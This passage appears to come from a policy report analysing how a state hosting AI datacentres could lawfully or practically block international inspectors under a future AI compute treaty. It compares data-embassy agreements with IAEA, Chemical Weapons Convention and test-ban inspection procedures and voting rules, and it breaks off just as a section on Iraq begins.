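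It is unclear whether Article 36 applies to international inspectors, because an inspectorate set up by many states is not obviously a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. The article covers only data stored in China, so it would not by itself stop an operator in H from showing inspectors what a Chinese customer had run there. It also restricts companies, not the Chinese government, which can approve a disclosure and is required by the article to handle foreign requests in accordance with China's treaties. Other Chinese rules could still cause difficulty, such as the security assessment companies must pass before sending important data abroad.

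European laws also leave room for treaties. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is normally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. A French law of 1968 forbids people to disclose commercial and technical information for use in foreign proceedings, but makes an express exception for treaties. Such laws are mainly aimed at foreign governments that demand data on their own authority, but an inspection treaty that the state has joined could supply the legal basis for disclosure.

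After joining the treaty, H could not rely on its own secrecy statute to refuse inspection, and negotiators usually address secrets in the treaty itself. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement obliges the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Inspectors at a datacentre could also work under agreed limits, for example by counting chips without opening any files. H could still reasonably dispute how the inspectors worked, but it would not have good grounds to exclude them.

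### Unequal treatment

If a treaty opened datacentres in the Gulf and South-East Asia to inspectors while the United States and China kept their own sites closed, a host state could object that the states with the most computing power had written the rules to preserve their lead. It could add that a promise of restraint gives little assurance if nobody may inspect the countries most able to break it.

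The Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn complaints of unequal treatment for decades, because it exempts the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from the safeguards that other members must accept. To reduce this inequality, the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open their civil plants to inspection. All five have since made voluntary agreements with the IAEA, which inspects only a few of the facilities on offer. India never joined the treaty, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Brazil joined, but its National Defence Strategy of 2008 ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament.

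A state cannot escape a treaty merely because the bargain was unequal, although a treaty is void if another state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Brazil therefore continues to admit inspectors under its existing agreements. But the other members cannot oblige it to accept the Additional Protocol, which would let the IAEA visit more places. Similarly, H could comply fully with an unequal AI treaty and refuse every later improvement, which would be a serious loss because the hardware changes every year or two.

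This objection is easier for the other states to answer than the other objections, at least on paper. If the treaty covered every datacentre above a certain electrical power, in any country, the United States and China would receive most of the inspections. A treaty that exempted them would miss most of the world's AI compute, but including them would require both governments to agree.

### Immunity of state-owned property

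International law protects a government's property from other governments. The traditional reasoning is that states are equals with no authority over one another, so one state's courts may not try another state or seize its property. The protection is strongest for embassies, warships and military equipment, and weaker for commercial property, which the UN's 2004 convention on state immunity allows courts to seize in some circumstances to satisfy a judgment.

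If the host state owns a datacentre campus on its own territory, state immunity adds little to its power to refuse inspection. Before it joins an inspection treaty, it can already keep inspectors out because the campus is on its territory. After it joins, it has consented to inspections, and immunity from trial and seizure doesn't block them because inspectors don't try the state or seize its property.

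A foreign state has a better case if its government owns a campus in the host state. A hall that ran the foreign state's military computing would probably be immune from seizure by the host's courts, and the host could tell inspectors that it had no authority to open another state's property. A sovereign wealth fund's shares in an ordinary company would not normally give the company's datacentres this protection, because the company is a separate legal person.

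States do give up such protection by treaty. The United States let Soviet inspectors into its missile bases, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers military and government sites as well as private ones. But two governments can agree to strengthen the protection, and several have begun to do so for datacentres.

### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

Estonia set up the first data embassy so that copies of essential government records would survive a disaster or an attack at home. According to Euronews (2019), it had worked with Microsoft in 2014 to test a privately owned public cloud, which many customers share, but the trial did not give it the control it wanted. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg for protected space, which cost 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year. Monaco launched a data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies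 in Luxembourg*.

The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill to approve the Estonian agreement, includes the agreement's full text and an official commentary. Luxembourg provides the room and Estonia owns the equipment in it. Article 3 makes the premises "inviolable", so nobody may search them or seize them for a debt. No Luxembourg official may enter without approval from Estonia's authorised representative, though the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Article 5 gives the equipment immunity from every form of legal process. Article 6 treats whatever Estonia stores there as its state archives, which are also inviolable.

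Article 3 bars people who exercise public authority for Luxembourg from entering. International inspectors do not exercise that authority, so the agreement arguably leaves a gap for them, but the official commentary supports a broader reading, in which nobody may enter without Estonia's authorisation. Article 4 also obliges Luxembourg to protect the premises against "any intrusion", which would presumably include inspectors who came without Estonia's approval. Even if inspectors got in and counted the machines, Article 6 would still protect the files.

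Siim Sikkut, Estonia's chief information officer at the time, described the site to Euronews as "our territory, our jurisdiction". But the agreement transfers no land, and Luxembourg's law still applies where international and European law allow it. According to the commentary, the datacentre is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not cover it.

Whether the data hall is under the guest state's jurisdiction or control could matter a great deal under an AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose the host state had joined the treaty but the guest state, whose machines the host protects, had not. The host would owe inspectors full access to the hall, which it had promised not to enter, unless the hall were under the guest's jurisdiction or control. In that case, the host would only have to take all necessary measures to arrange access.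 A host could therefore reduce its duties by granting data embassy status to a friendly government outside the treaty.

Article 7 forbids Estonia to use the premises in ways incompatible with international law. If a guest state used similar premises for a prohibited training run, the host could accuse it of breaching this rule. But the article does not give the host a right to enter. The host would have to negotiate and then go to arbitration, where appointing the arbitrators alone could take more than three months. Ending the agreement requires 24 months' notice, enough time for eight training runs of 90 days each. Even after the agreement ended, the host could hand over the equipment and data only to the guest state.

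### Bahrain's law and Saudi Arabia's draft

Bahrain protects customers' data through domestic law but does not make the datacentre building inviolable. Under *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (English text from the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018), a foreign customer's content in a designated datacentre falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home state, if Bahrain's Council of Ministers has also designated that state. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) mentions Switzerland as a country whose law can apply to data in Bahrain.

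The decree defines customer content to include "computational results" that the customer obtains from the service, which would seem to cover the weights of a model trained there. The operator's own records, such as which customer had which chips and for how long, appear to fall outside the definition. Bahrain could therefore probably admit inspectors to the building and order the operator to show them those records, but it would need the cooperation of the customer's home state before they could examine the model. The home state could cooperate by issuing a final order to disclose the content, which Bahrain's authorities must enforce on request.

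Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would offer foreign governments and companies a choice of three arrangements. CST (2025), the Saudi communications regulator, consulted the public on it from 14 April to 14 May 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* explains how they differ:

| Type of hub | Who would use it | Protection from the Saudi authorities |
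|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, exclusively | Immunities for staff, premises, communications, data and technology, on terms set by a bilateral agreement |
| Extended | A foreign operator whose government guarantees its compliance | Foreign law applies, under a bilateral agreement |
| Virtual | Customers of a commercial service provider | The courts and authorities of the customer's home state have exclusive jurisdiction over its content |

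Saudi Arabia would keep more freedom to intervene than Luxembourg has. It could act against content in a virtual hub if it reasonably considered that hosting the content might harm the Kingdom or another state. Such content might include a training run that breached a treaty. To protect its security or sovereignty, it could also end any arrangement, but the hub's protection would then continue for at least 120 days. Bahrain's decree has the same 120-day period after the government withdraws a designation. A 90-day training run could start on the day of the notice and finish a month before the protection expired.

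The Saudi proposal still appears to be a draft, so no government can yet rely on its immunities. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not yet enacted, and the World Economic Forum called it a draft in May 2026. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, a July 2026 survey of new Saudi AI policies by the consultancy DGA Group, does not list it.

### Proposals for AI computing in 2026

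The Estonian data embassy only stored backups, so inspectors of AI datacentres would have little interest in it. More recent proposals would extend similar protection to large-scale AI computing. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel compared a planned set of common rules to a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies". According to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), Fasel took traditional embassies as the model because the host state has no access to their premises or data. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, saw the idea as a way for countries short of water and energy to place datacentres elsewhere.

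Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's AI work, suggested that governments might keep training at home and let only inference cross borders. If they all did so, data embassies would be much less of a problem for a treaty that limited training. But relying on this would be risky, because the same chips can do both training and inference, and the host would have promised not to inspect them.

The World Economic Forum's framework, published in May, recommends that host and guest strictly define and log any request for access by the host or third parties. An independent body, such as a joint commission, would regularly review audit results and technical data from the site, and operators would commission independent audits and AI safety evaluations. These records could be very useful to international inspectors, but the framework gives inspectors no right to see them. It also favours encryption for which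 no intermediary holds the keys.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) places digital embassies on a scale from simple backups to foreign computing capacity for AI work that a state cannot run at home. It asks hosts to commit to non-interference and continuous access. Guest states would keep permanent control of encryption, access and "auditability", so they would presumably decide who could audit their systems. The institute recognises that a host must retain enough control to meet its domestic legal and security obligations, but it does not mention obligations under an inspection treaty. It also warns hosts that they could be drawn into their guests' conflicts, and that existing defence guarantees may not cover a guest's systems.

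### The guest state's second veto

Suppose H joins an AI treaty and sincerely wants inspectors to visit the campus. It has already leased one hall to a guest state on the Estonian model, and promised that nobody will enter without the guest's approval. The inspectors now need the consent of two governments. H can keep them out of the country, and the guest can keep them out of the hall. The position would be easier under a law like Bahrain's, which protects only content:

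| What the inspectors want to do | Whose consent they need under an agreement like Luxembourg's | Whose consent they need under a law like Bahrain's |
|---|---|---|
| Read electricity meters outside the hall | H | H |
| Enter the hall and count the chips | H and the guest state | H |
| Read the operator's records of who used the chips | H, and the guest state if it stores them in the hall | H, probably |
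| Examine a customer's files or trained model | H and the guest state | H and the customer's home state |

With only the electricity readings, inspectors could not tell what the chips had computed.

The host state's legal position depends on whether the guest state has also joined the inspection treaty. If both have joined and the treaty is later than their data embassy agreement, Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally gives the treaty priority between them. If the guest has not joined, the host is still bound by the earlier agreement. It must then either break that agreement or deny the other treaty members the access it owes them. A binding Security Council decision would override the data embassy agreement, but a guest that was a permanent member could veto it.

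The Estonian agreement, Bahrain's decree and the two 2026 proposals make no exception for international inspection. Pinsent Masons mentions none in its account of the Saudi draft, although CST describes the draft in general terms as consistent with international treaty frameworks. The drafters may not have considered the question, since no AI inspection treaty existed when they wrote.

An exception for inspectors would be easy to draft. The Estonian agreement already presumes approval for firefighters to enter, and a new agreement could do the same for inspectors under any treaty that the host joins. The harder problem is commercial, because countries such as Switzerland and Malaysia are competing to host foreign governments' computing, and a host that was alone in insisting on the exception might lose customers to the others. An inspection treaty could remove this disadvantage among its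 members by forbidding them to grant inviolability to any large datacentre without including the exception, but hosts outside the treaty could still offer datacentres that inspectors may not enter.

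## Where in an inspection a state can say no

A state may be able to refuse an international inspection at each of its several steps. It can reject the inspectors, oppose the visit, delay the journey, keep the team out of certain buildings or restrict what it measures. The default also matters, because some rules let an inspection continue unless somebody stops it, while others require the inspectors to wait for approval.

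The IAEA works under two main sets of rules. States without nuclear weapons sign comprehensive safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms. The agency mostly uses these agreements to check nuclear material that the state has declared. It added the broader Additional Protocol in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme.

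The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections and lets any member demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would let inspectors search an area for signs of a nuclear explosion. It is not in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

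The simplest way for a state to refuse inspection is not to accept the rules. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) counts 144 states that had an Additional Protocol, which sets stronger nuclear inspection rules, in force at the end of 2025. The UAE and Bahrain are among them. Several countries that want to host foreign datacentres do not have one in force. Malaysia signed in 2005 but has never brought its protocol into force, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar are not on the list.

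### Accepting inspectors and issuing visas

Before any visit, the inspecting organisation tells the state which inspectors it proposes to use, a procedure called inspector designation. *Part II General Rules of Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the rules for chemical weapons inspections. The organisation preparing for the test-ban treaty publishes that treaty's text (CTBTO, 2022).

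| Rules | Time the state has to object | If the state does not reply | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA comprehensive agreement | 30 days to answer | The inspector is not accepted | "As quickly as possible" |
| Additional Protocol | Three months | The inspector is accepted | Within one month of a request, valid for at least a year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 30 days after acknowledging the list | The inspector is accepted | Within 30 days of acknowledging the list, valid for at least two years |
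| Test-ban treaty | 30 days after acknowledging the list | The inspector is accepted | Within 48 hours of an application, or immediately on arrival |

The comprehensive agreement gives the state the most control. Under paragraph 9, the IAEA must obtain the state's consent to each inspector. The state can object at the start or later, and the agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-member executive body. But the agreement does not define how many refusals are too many, and a state can present each one as an objection to a particular person.

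The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a state object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anybody named on the team. Otherwise, it could reject the team's members after they landed. The test-ban treaty has the same two rules. Under both treaties, a state must accept enough inspectors to make the work possible, and each organisation's head can refer a shortage to its Executive Council.

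Even after a state has accepted an inspector, a slow consulate can delay the inspection without clearly breaking any rule, because the comprehensive agreement sets no deadline for issuing visas. Chemical inspectors, by contrast, should have their visas long before anybody chooses a site.

The right to reject individual inspectors at the designation stage could be a particularly useful veto for a state that hosts AI datacentres. Few people can interpret the records of a large training cluster, and many of them have worked for American or Chinese companies. The host could plausibly object that anyone with that background might pass commercial secrets to a former employer. Each objection might be reasonable, but together they could leave an inspection team able to do little more than count chips.

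### Authorising the visit

The IAEA does not need permission for a routine inspection under a comprehensive agreement. It gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week for most others, and it can make some visits unannounced. The agreement limits the number and scope of these visits. A reactor, for example, can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. Inspectors may normally see only the records and the "strategic points" agreed in advance.

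Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection if the information from the state and from routine visits is inadequate, and this inspection can cover places that routine visits do not. Under paragraph 77, the state and the agency must first consult, and the agency may then obtain wider access "in agreement with the State". A state that disagrees can ask the Board to consider the question, and either side can take the dispute to arbitration. Each side has 30 days to appoint an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators have another 30 days to choose a third, so a reluctant state could delay just the creation of the tribunal by about two months.

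The Board can avoid this delay. Paragraph 18 of the agreement lets it call on the state to act immediately, even while a dispute is under way, if it decides that action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification. Paragraph 19 lets it report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. It can therefore contest a special inspection, but not indefinitely. However, the Board cannot force a state to admit inspectors, and North Korea still kept them out in 1993.

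The Additional Protocol does not require the state to agree to each visit. Its drafters called these visits "complementary access". A speaker in training material from PNNL, an American national laboratory, recalls that they avoided the word "inspection" because the older agreement already had its own categories of inspection. The agency must give 24 hours' written notice with its reasons. Inspectors already on a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice or, in exceptional cases, less.

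The state has some protection. The agency may not check its declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If a visit is meant to resolve a question or an inconsistency, the state normally has a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. But the state cannot call a vote or wait for arbitration before the visit.

A challenge inspection starts when one government accuses another. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

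The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. If the Council does not meet or cannot agree, the inspection goes ahead. Diplomats call this a "red light" procedure.

The test-ban treaty has a "green light" procedure instead. The accusing state must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, its own lawful technical monitoring, or both. The inspected state learns of the request within six hours and has up to 72 hours to respond to questions about it. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and all preparations stop unless at least 30 of its 51 members vote in favour.

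This number was a political compromise, exactly halfway between the simple majority of 26 votes required in an earlier draft and the two-thirds majority of 34 that China pressed for. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the five recognised nuclear-weapon states made deals with each other on significant aspects of verification, and states without nuclear weapons turned to the preamble as one of the few parts they still hoped to influence.

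### How many friends a host needs

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, meaning at least 31, vote to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead requires at least 30 votes in its Executive Council to approve an on-site inspection.

| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban inspection |
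|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | 41 | 51 |
| Result if nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not happen |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Fewest members who can stop it | 31 | 22 |
| Fewest who can stop it if the accusing and inspected states are both on the Council | 31 of the other 39 | 20 of the other 49 |

The last row differs because neither the accusing state nor the inspected state may vote under either treaty, while the number of votes required stays the same. In the chemical case, this makes an inspection harder to stop, because the inspected state loses its own vote and still needs 31 others. (The threshold is 31 because the text refers to "all its members", though one could argue for 30, which is three quarters of the 39 voting members.) In the test-ban case, the accusing state cannot vote for its own request, so a smaller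 group of other members can block it.

A host with powerful friends would therefore much prefer the test-ban rule. Under it, 22 members could block an inspection by abstaining or staying away, without having to defend the host in public or claim that the accusation was absurd. To stop a chemical inspection, 31 governments would have to take the host's side within 12 hours, most of them without time to study the evidence.

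The OPCW's Council voted in April 2018 on a Russian proposal for a joint investigation with Britain into the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. Six members voted for it, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. If the Council had split the same way over a request to inspect a site in Russia, with six members siding with Russia and 15 supporting the inspection, Russia would have needed at least 25 more votes to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty's voting proportions, the inspection would have needed about 25 votes in favour, so 15 would have been too few.

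The test-ban treaty also divides its Council's seats among six regions, which makes blocking an inspection a little harder. Africa has ten seats, North America and Western Europe together have ten, and no other region has more than nine. A host that needs 22 members to withhold support must therefore find them in at least three regions. A country with large trade, aid or technology programmes might well be able to do this.

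The host's allies on the Council get further chances to limit a test-ban inspection after it has started. The inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. The inspectors need 26 votes in favour to drill, or to extend the inspection by up to 70 days beyond the normal 60. The host's allies could therefore let the inspection proceed and later block the drilling that might produce proof.

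The IAEA's Board generally decides by a simple majority of members present and voting. If all 35 members vote, 18 can call on a state to admit inspectors. If 12 abstain, only 12 of the remaining 23 are needed, so an ally has to vote no to help much. But if the Board reports the state to the Security Council, a single ally among the five permanent members can veto action against it.

A rule that makes inspections hard to stop also makes them easier to abuse. A hostile government could request repeated inspections of the campus in H to learn its layout or disrupt its work. The chemical weapons treaty's Council reviews afterwards whether a state has abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making that state pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty's Council could also suspend an abusive state's right to make requests, and no member would have to accept two test-ban inspections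 at once. These penalties don't block the first inspection, but a stricter vote in advance might.

### Reaching the site

The most detailed timetable is for chemical challenge inspections, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accusing state draws a boundary, called the requested perimeter, around the site it wants inspected. If the inspected state dislikes this line, the longest permitted timetable is as follows:

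| Latest time after the team lands | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | The state has started to record vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 hours | The state has proposed an alternative perimeter |
| 36 hours | The team has reached the alternative perimeter and can begin to monitor the exits |
| 108 hours | The team has access inside the requested perimeter |

The last figure includes up to 72 hours of negotiation after the team reaches the site. The inspected state also gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands, so it can have five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in. It can't use the negotiation to exclude a building, because any alternative perimeter it proposes must include the whole requested perimeter. If the two sides don't agree, the alternative perimeter becomes final.

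Inspectors can enter a site much sooner if the state has declared it. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and for most types of declared site it must be given access after a briefing and discussion of no more than three hours. A datacentre treaty with a similar distinction would let inspectors into a registered campus within about a day, but an unregistered one could stay closed for most of a week.

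Five days may be too little time to remove a chemical production line, and would be too little to remove half a million chips unnoticed, particularly as inspectors can check lorries leaving the site. Data is much easier to remove. An operator could delete its records or send a trained model to another country through a network cable. The Convention also exempts people on foot and personal passenger cars from exit checks, and either could carry a storage drive. A datacentre treaty would therefore need a duty to preserve records from the moment of notice, and probably copies held elsewhere.

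The test-ban treaty allows more time than the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a challenge inspection, because the evidence lasts longer. The team must arrive within six days of the request, with at least 24 hours' notice to the inspected state. It may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres with up to 40 people. A challenge inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it, so that state can refuse more time even when the team is close to an answer.

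The host state can delay inspectors in many practical ways on their way to the site. If the chemical inspectors need a special flight, the state must approve the flight plan at least three hours before the aircraft leaves its last airfield before entering the country. The state must do "everything in its power" to bring the team safely to the site, but it also controls the airspace, the escorts and the roads. It can say that fighting has closed the route or that a bridge is unsafe. During an attack like the drone strikes of March 2026, this could be true. The Convention has no separate procedure for checking such a claim, so the Director-General would have to decide whether to wait or to report obstruction.

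### Entering buildings

Most inspection rules give the strongest access to places that the state has already told inspectors about. The Additional Protocol is a clear example. Article 5 covers three groups of places:

| Place | What the state owes | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of a declared nuclear site, and certain other declared places | Access | None in the article |
| Places connected with declared research, manufacturing or imports | Access | If it is "unable", every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
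| Any other location that the agency names | Access for environmental sampling there | If it is "unable", every reasonable effort at adjacent locations or by other means |

The protocol doesn't define "unable". In the ordinary meaning of the word, a state is unable to give access to a building that is on fire, and perhaps to one whose owner has a right under national law to exclude visitors. The word should not cover a government that merely prefers to keep the building closed. But the state makes the claim first, and the agency has to consider whatever substitute the state offers, such as samples from the street outside.

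If an AI treaty used the same categories, inspectors could ask to see any hall on the declared campus in H at short notice. They would have a weaker right to enter a warehouse elsewhere in H that they suspected of holding undeclared chips, and H could offer them something other than entry. Soil and dust samples taken outside a closed building can reveal traces of nuclear material, but they reveal little about chips, so inspectors would have to measure the building's electricity use or heat instead.

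A comprehensive safeguards agreement allows a state to limit access in "unusual circumstances", if it promptly arranges another way for the agency to do its work. The Director General must report every such arrangement to the Board.

The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the inspected state to provide access within the requested perimeter, but the inspection team must negotiate with the state over access to particular rooms. The state must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitution's rules on property and searches, and it may protect its national security. It may not use these rights to conceal a violation. If it keeps a room closed, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. The test-ban treaty has similar limits. These arrangements, known as managed access, can protect both legitimate and illegal secrets.

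Both treaties require the final report to describe how much access the inspectors had, so a partial refusal goes on record. The accusing state may also send an observer. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the report must mention the refusal. An inspected state can withhold some access and still claim to have cooperated, but other members can compare that claim with the inspectors' account.

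### Measuring and taking samples

Inspectors who enter a building may still be unable to collect the evidence they need. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA may measure all the nuclear material it covers and check the operator's instruments, but it needs the state's consent to install equipment or attach its own seals. On a declared site, the Additional Protocol allows inspectors to make visual observations, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and attach seals.

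At an undeclared location that the agency has named, the protocol requires inspectors to take environmental samples first. They may use visual observation and radiation detectors only if the sample results do not resolve the question. The agency may not ask a state for access to take samples across a wide area until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state check the team's equipment at the airport and exclude items that do not match an approved description or lack the proper documents. Staff of the facility or the state normally take the samples while inspectors watch, unless the state has agreed in advance to let the inspectors take them. The state may keep duplicates. Inspectors can send samples off-site for analysis if they consider it necessary, and at least two approved laboratories must then analyse them.

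Inspectors may interview staff, but a representative of the state has the right to be present and can object to questions as irrelevant. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves. To see a machine running, they must ask the facility's representative, who has to comply "to the extent possible".

This last rule would matter a great deal in a datacentre. An inspector who wanted to know whether a group of chips could train a large model might ask the operator to run a test on them. The operator could reply that the test would interrupt a hospital's service or expose another customer's files. An inspector's laptop might serve the same purpose as a sampling kit in a chemical inspection, but the host could have good security reasons to keep it off the network. If the treaty did not specify the permitted tests, the host and the operator could object to each one as it came up.

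Lists of approved equipment also cause delay. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention approve its list at their conference, and the test-ban treaty would have a similar procedure. Chemical detection methods change slowly enough for this to work reasonably well. AI hardware changes much faster, so a few governments could leave inspectors unable to examine the newest chips by delaying approval of new tools.

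### Vetoes in national law

Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the US president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the president determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The act does not require the president to convince a court or the OPCW of the threat.

The Convention does not contain this power. An inspected state may protect sensitive equipment and negotiate access to particular rooms, but may not cancel a challenge inspection. If a president used section 307 to turn a team away, the refusal would be lawful under American law but would breach the Convention. The OPCW's members could condemn it but could not force entry. No president appears to have used the power to stop a challenge inspection, since nobody has requested one.

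The same act forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. This conflicts with their right under the Convention to have samples analysed elsewhere. American laboratories could still do the work, but other members would then have to trust results produced inside the inspected state.

A judge may also refuse entry. If the owner of a private site does not consent to a challenge inspection, American law requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly allows for this, because states may take account of constitutional rules on searches, and the 108 hours before entry leave time for a hearing. If the judge refused the warrant, the government would still have to look for another way to answer the accusation.

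The American Additional Protocol is different because the veto is in the international agreement itself. It excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance" and to associated locations or information, and the US government decides when the exclusion applies. The foreword to the model protocol lets each nuclear-weapon state choose which measures it will accept, so when the United States invokes the exclusion, it is exercising a right that the IAEA accepted. The letter that sent the protocol to the president, published with *Article-by-Article Analysis* as *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), mentions a further arrangement on measures to protect such information.

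US regulations add further controls. The IAEA can visit locations on the US declaration but needs the US government's agreement to visit others, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a customs information site. The version on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, bars inspectors from seeing export-controlled arms technology without prior authorisation. The Commerce Department will not arrange access for wide-area sampling until the president has told Congress that the sampling may take place. A statute published on the legal site Counsel Stack requires the government to give the owner or occupant written notice before a visit, though the government may post the notice at the location if it cannot deliver it.

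These provisions matter for offshore datacentres because other governments can ask for the same terms. If the United States demanded a national security exclusion in an AI treaty, other parties would find it difficult to deny one to H. A campus that served both H's army and commercial customers could then fall partly or wholly outside inspection. A narrower exclusion might require the state to specify which halls were excluded and to offer other evidence about them. Negotiators would also have to review implementing laws before the treaty took effect, since a legislature can add a veto that is not in the treaty.

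### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

As of December 2026, more than 29 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, no member appears to have requested a challenge inspection. This needs some explanation, because the procedure gives the inspected state very few formal ways to refuse. Gade (2013), who spent nearly a decade as a chief inspector at the OPCW, also calls the procedure the most significant aspect of the Convention.

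Deterrence can explain at most part of why no state has used a challenge inspection. The OPCW's investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the Convention, and the United States has formally accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of violating it. None of these cases led to a challenge inspection; governments with serious suspicions have preferred other responses.

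Requesting an inspection can harm the accusing state. It has to name the site and provide the information behind its suspicion, which might reveal a spy or show what its satellites can see. The request is also a public accusation that may damage relations for years, and the accused state can respond with a request of its own.

The accuser could also be right and still fail to prove it. The inspection team might take five days to get inside and then have only three and a half days to work. In that time, a competent violator could clean a small laboratory or show inspectors an innocent use for its equipment. If the inspectors found nothing, the violator could cite their report for years. A government might reasonably prefer to leave a suspicion unresolved rather than risk an inspection that appeared to clear the suspect.

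Members can also use less confrontational procedures. Under Article IX, a member can ask another to explain a suspicious matter, and the other must answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Members have also asked the OPCW to analyse samples from attacks on their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. These requests don't give inspectors access to the suspect's laboratories, so they can't establish what is inside, but they let governments act without risking a failed inspection.

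No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and this probably makes a first request harder. The first inspection would be a major international event, but inspections would become more routine if states used them often. The INF Treaty avoided this problem because each side had a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that it could use without accusing the other of a violation. A government requesting a chemical challenge inspection has to claim publicly that another may have broken the Convention.

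### Formal, practical and political vetoes

Inspection vetoes can be formal, practical or political. A formal veto is a legal right to refuse, such as the right to reject an inspector, the ability of 22 members to stop a test-ban inspection, or the American national security exclusion. A state can generally use one without giving a convincing reason. Negotiators can remove a formal veto by changing the text, for example so that silence counts as acceptance, or so that an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

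H has a practical veto because it controls the territory. It can lose a visa application, close a road or let the operator delete records during a dispute over the inspection perimeter. These acts may breach the treaty, but H may also have a genuine excuse, which makes a breach hard to prove. Deadlines help because inspectors can report when H misses one. Issuing visas in advance and storing records outside H help more because they leave H with less to withhold.

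A political veto works through other governments, which may decide not to request an inspection, vote for it or punish a refusal. H could gain this protection from its investors, its military allies or the state that supplies its chips. If the campus is American-run, some of the governments best placed to demand an inspection might also have the most to lose from it.

The record of chemical weapons inspections suggests that removing the formal veto is not enough if each inspection depends on a government's willingness to accuse another. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections, which its own staff arrange, but no challenge inspections, which a government must request. The IAEA uses complementary access every year, and its officials decide when to ask for it. If an AI treaty relied on accusations, H's friends might be able to prevent a visit just by staying silent, whereas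 they would have to intervene openly if the inspectorate could choose sites without a government's request.

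## What happened when Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran refused inspectors

Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran have each refused inspections that they had a legal duty to allow. Their refusals are the best available evidence of what other governments can do when a state keeps inspectors out. Inspectors eventually reached most of the sites they wanted to visit in Iraq and Syria. They never carried out the inspection they requested in North Korea in 1993, and in December 2026 they were still waiting to enter Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

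When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can formally find it in non-compliance. The agency's Statute then requires the Board to report the state to the UN Security Council, which is called referral. The Council can order the state to cooperate, impose sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes the decision. North Korea, Syria and Iran all went through this procedure, but in Iraq the Security Council ordered the inspections itself.

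### Iraq: inspections ordered by the Security Council

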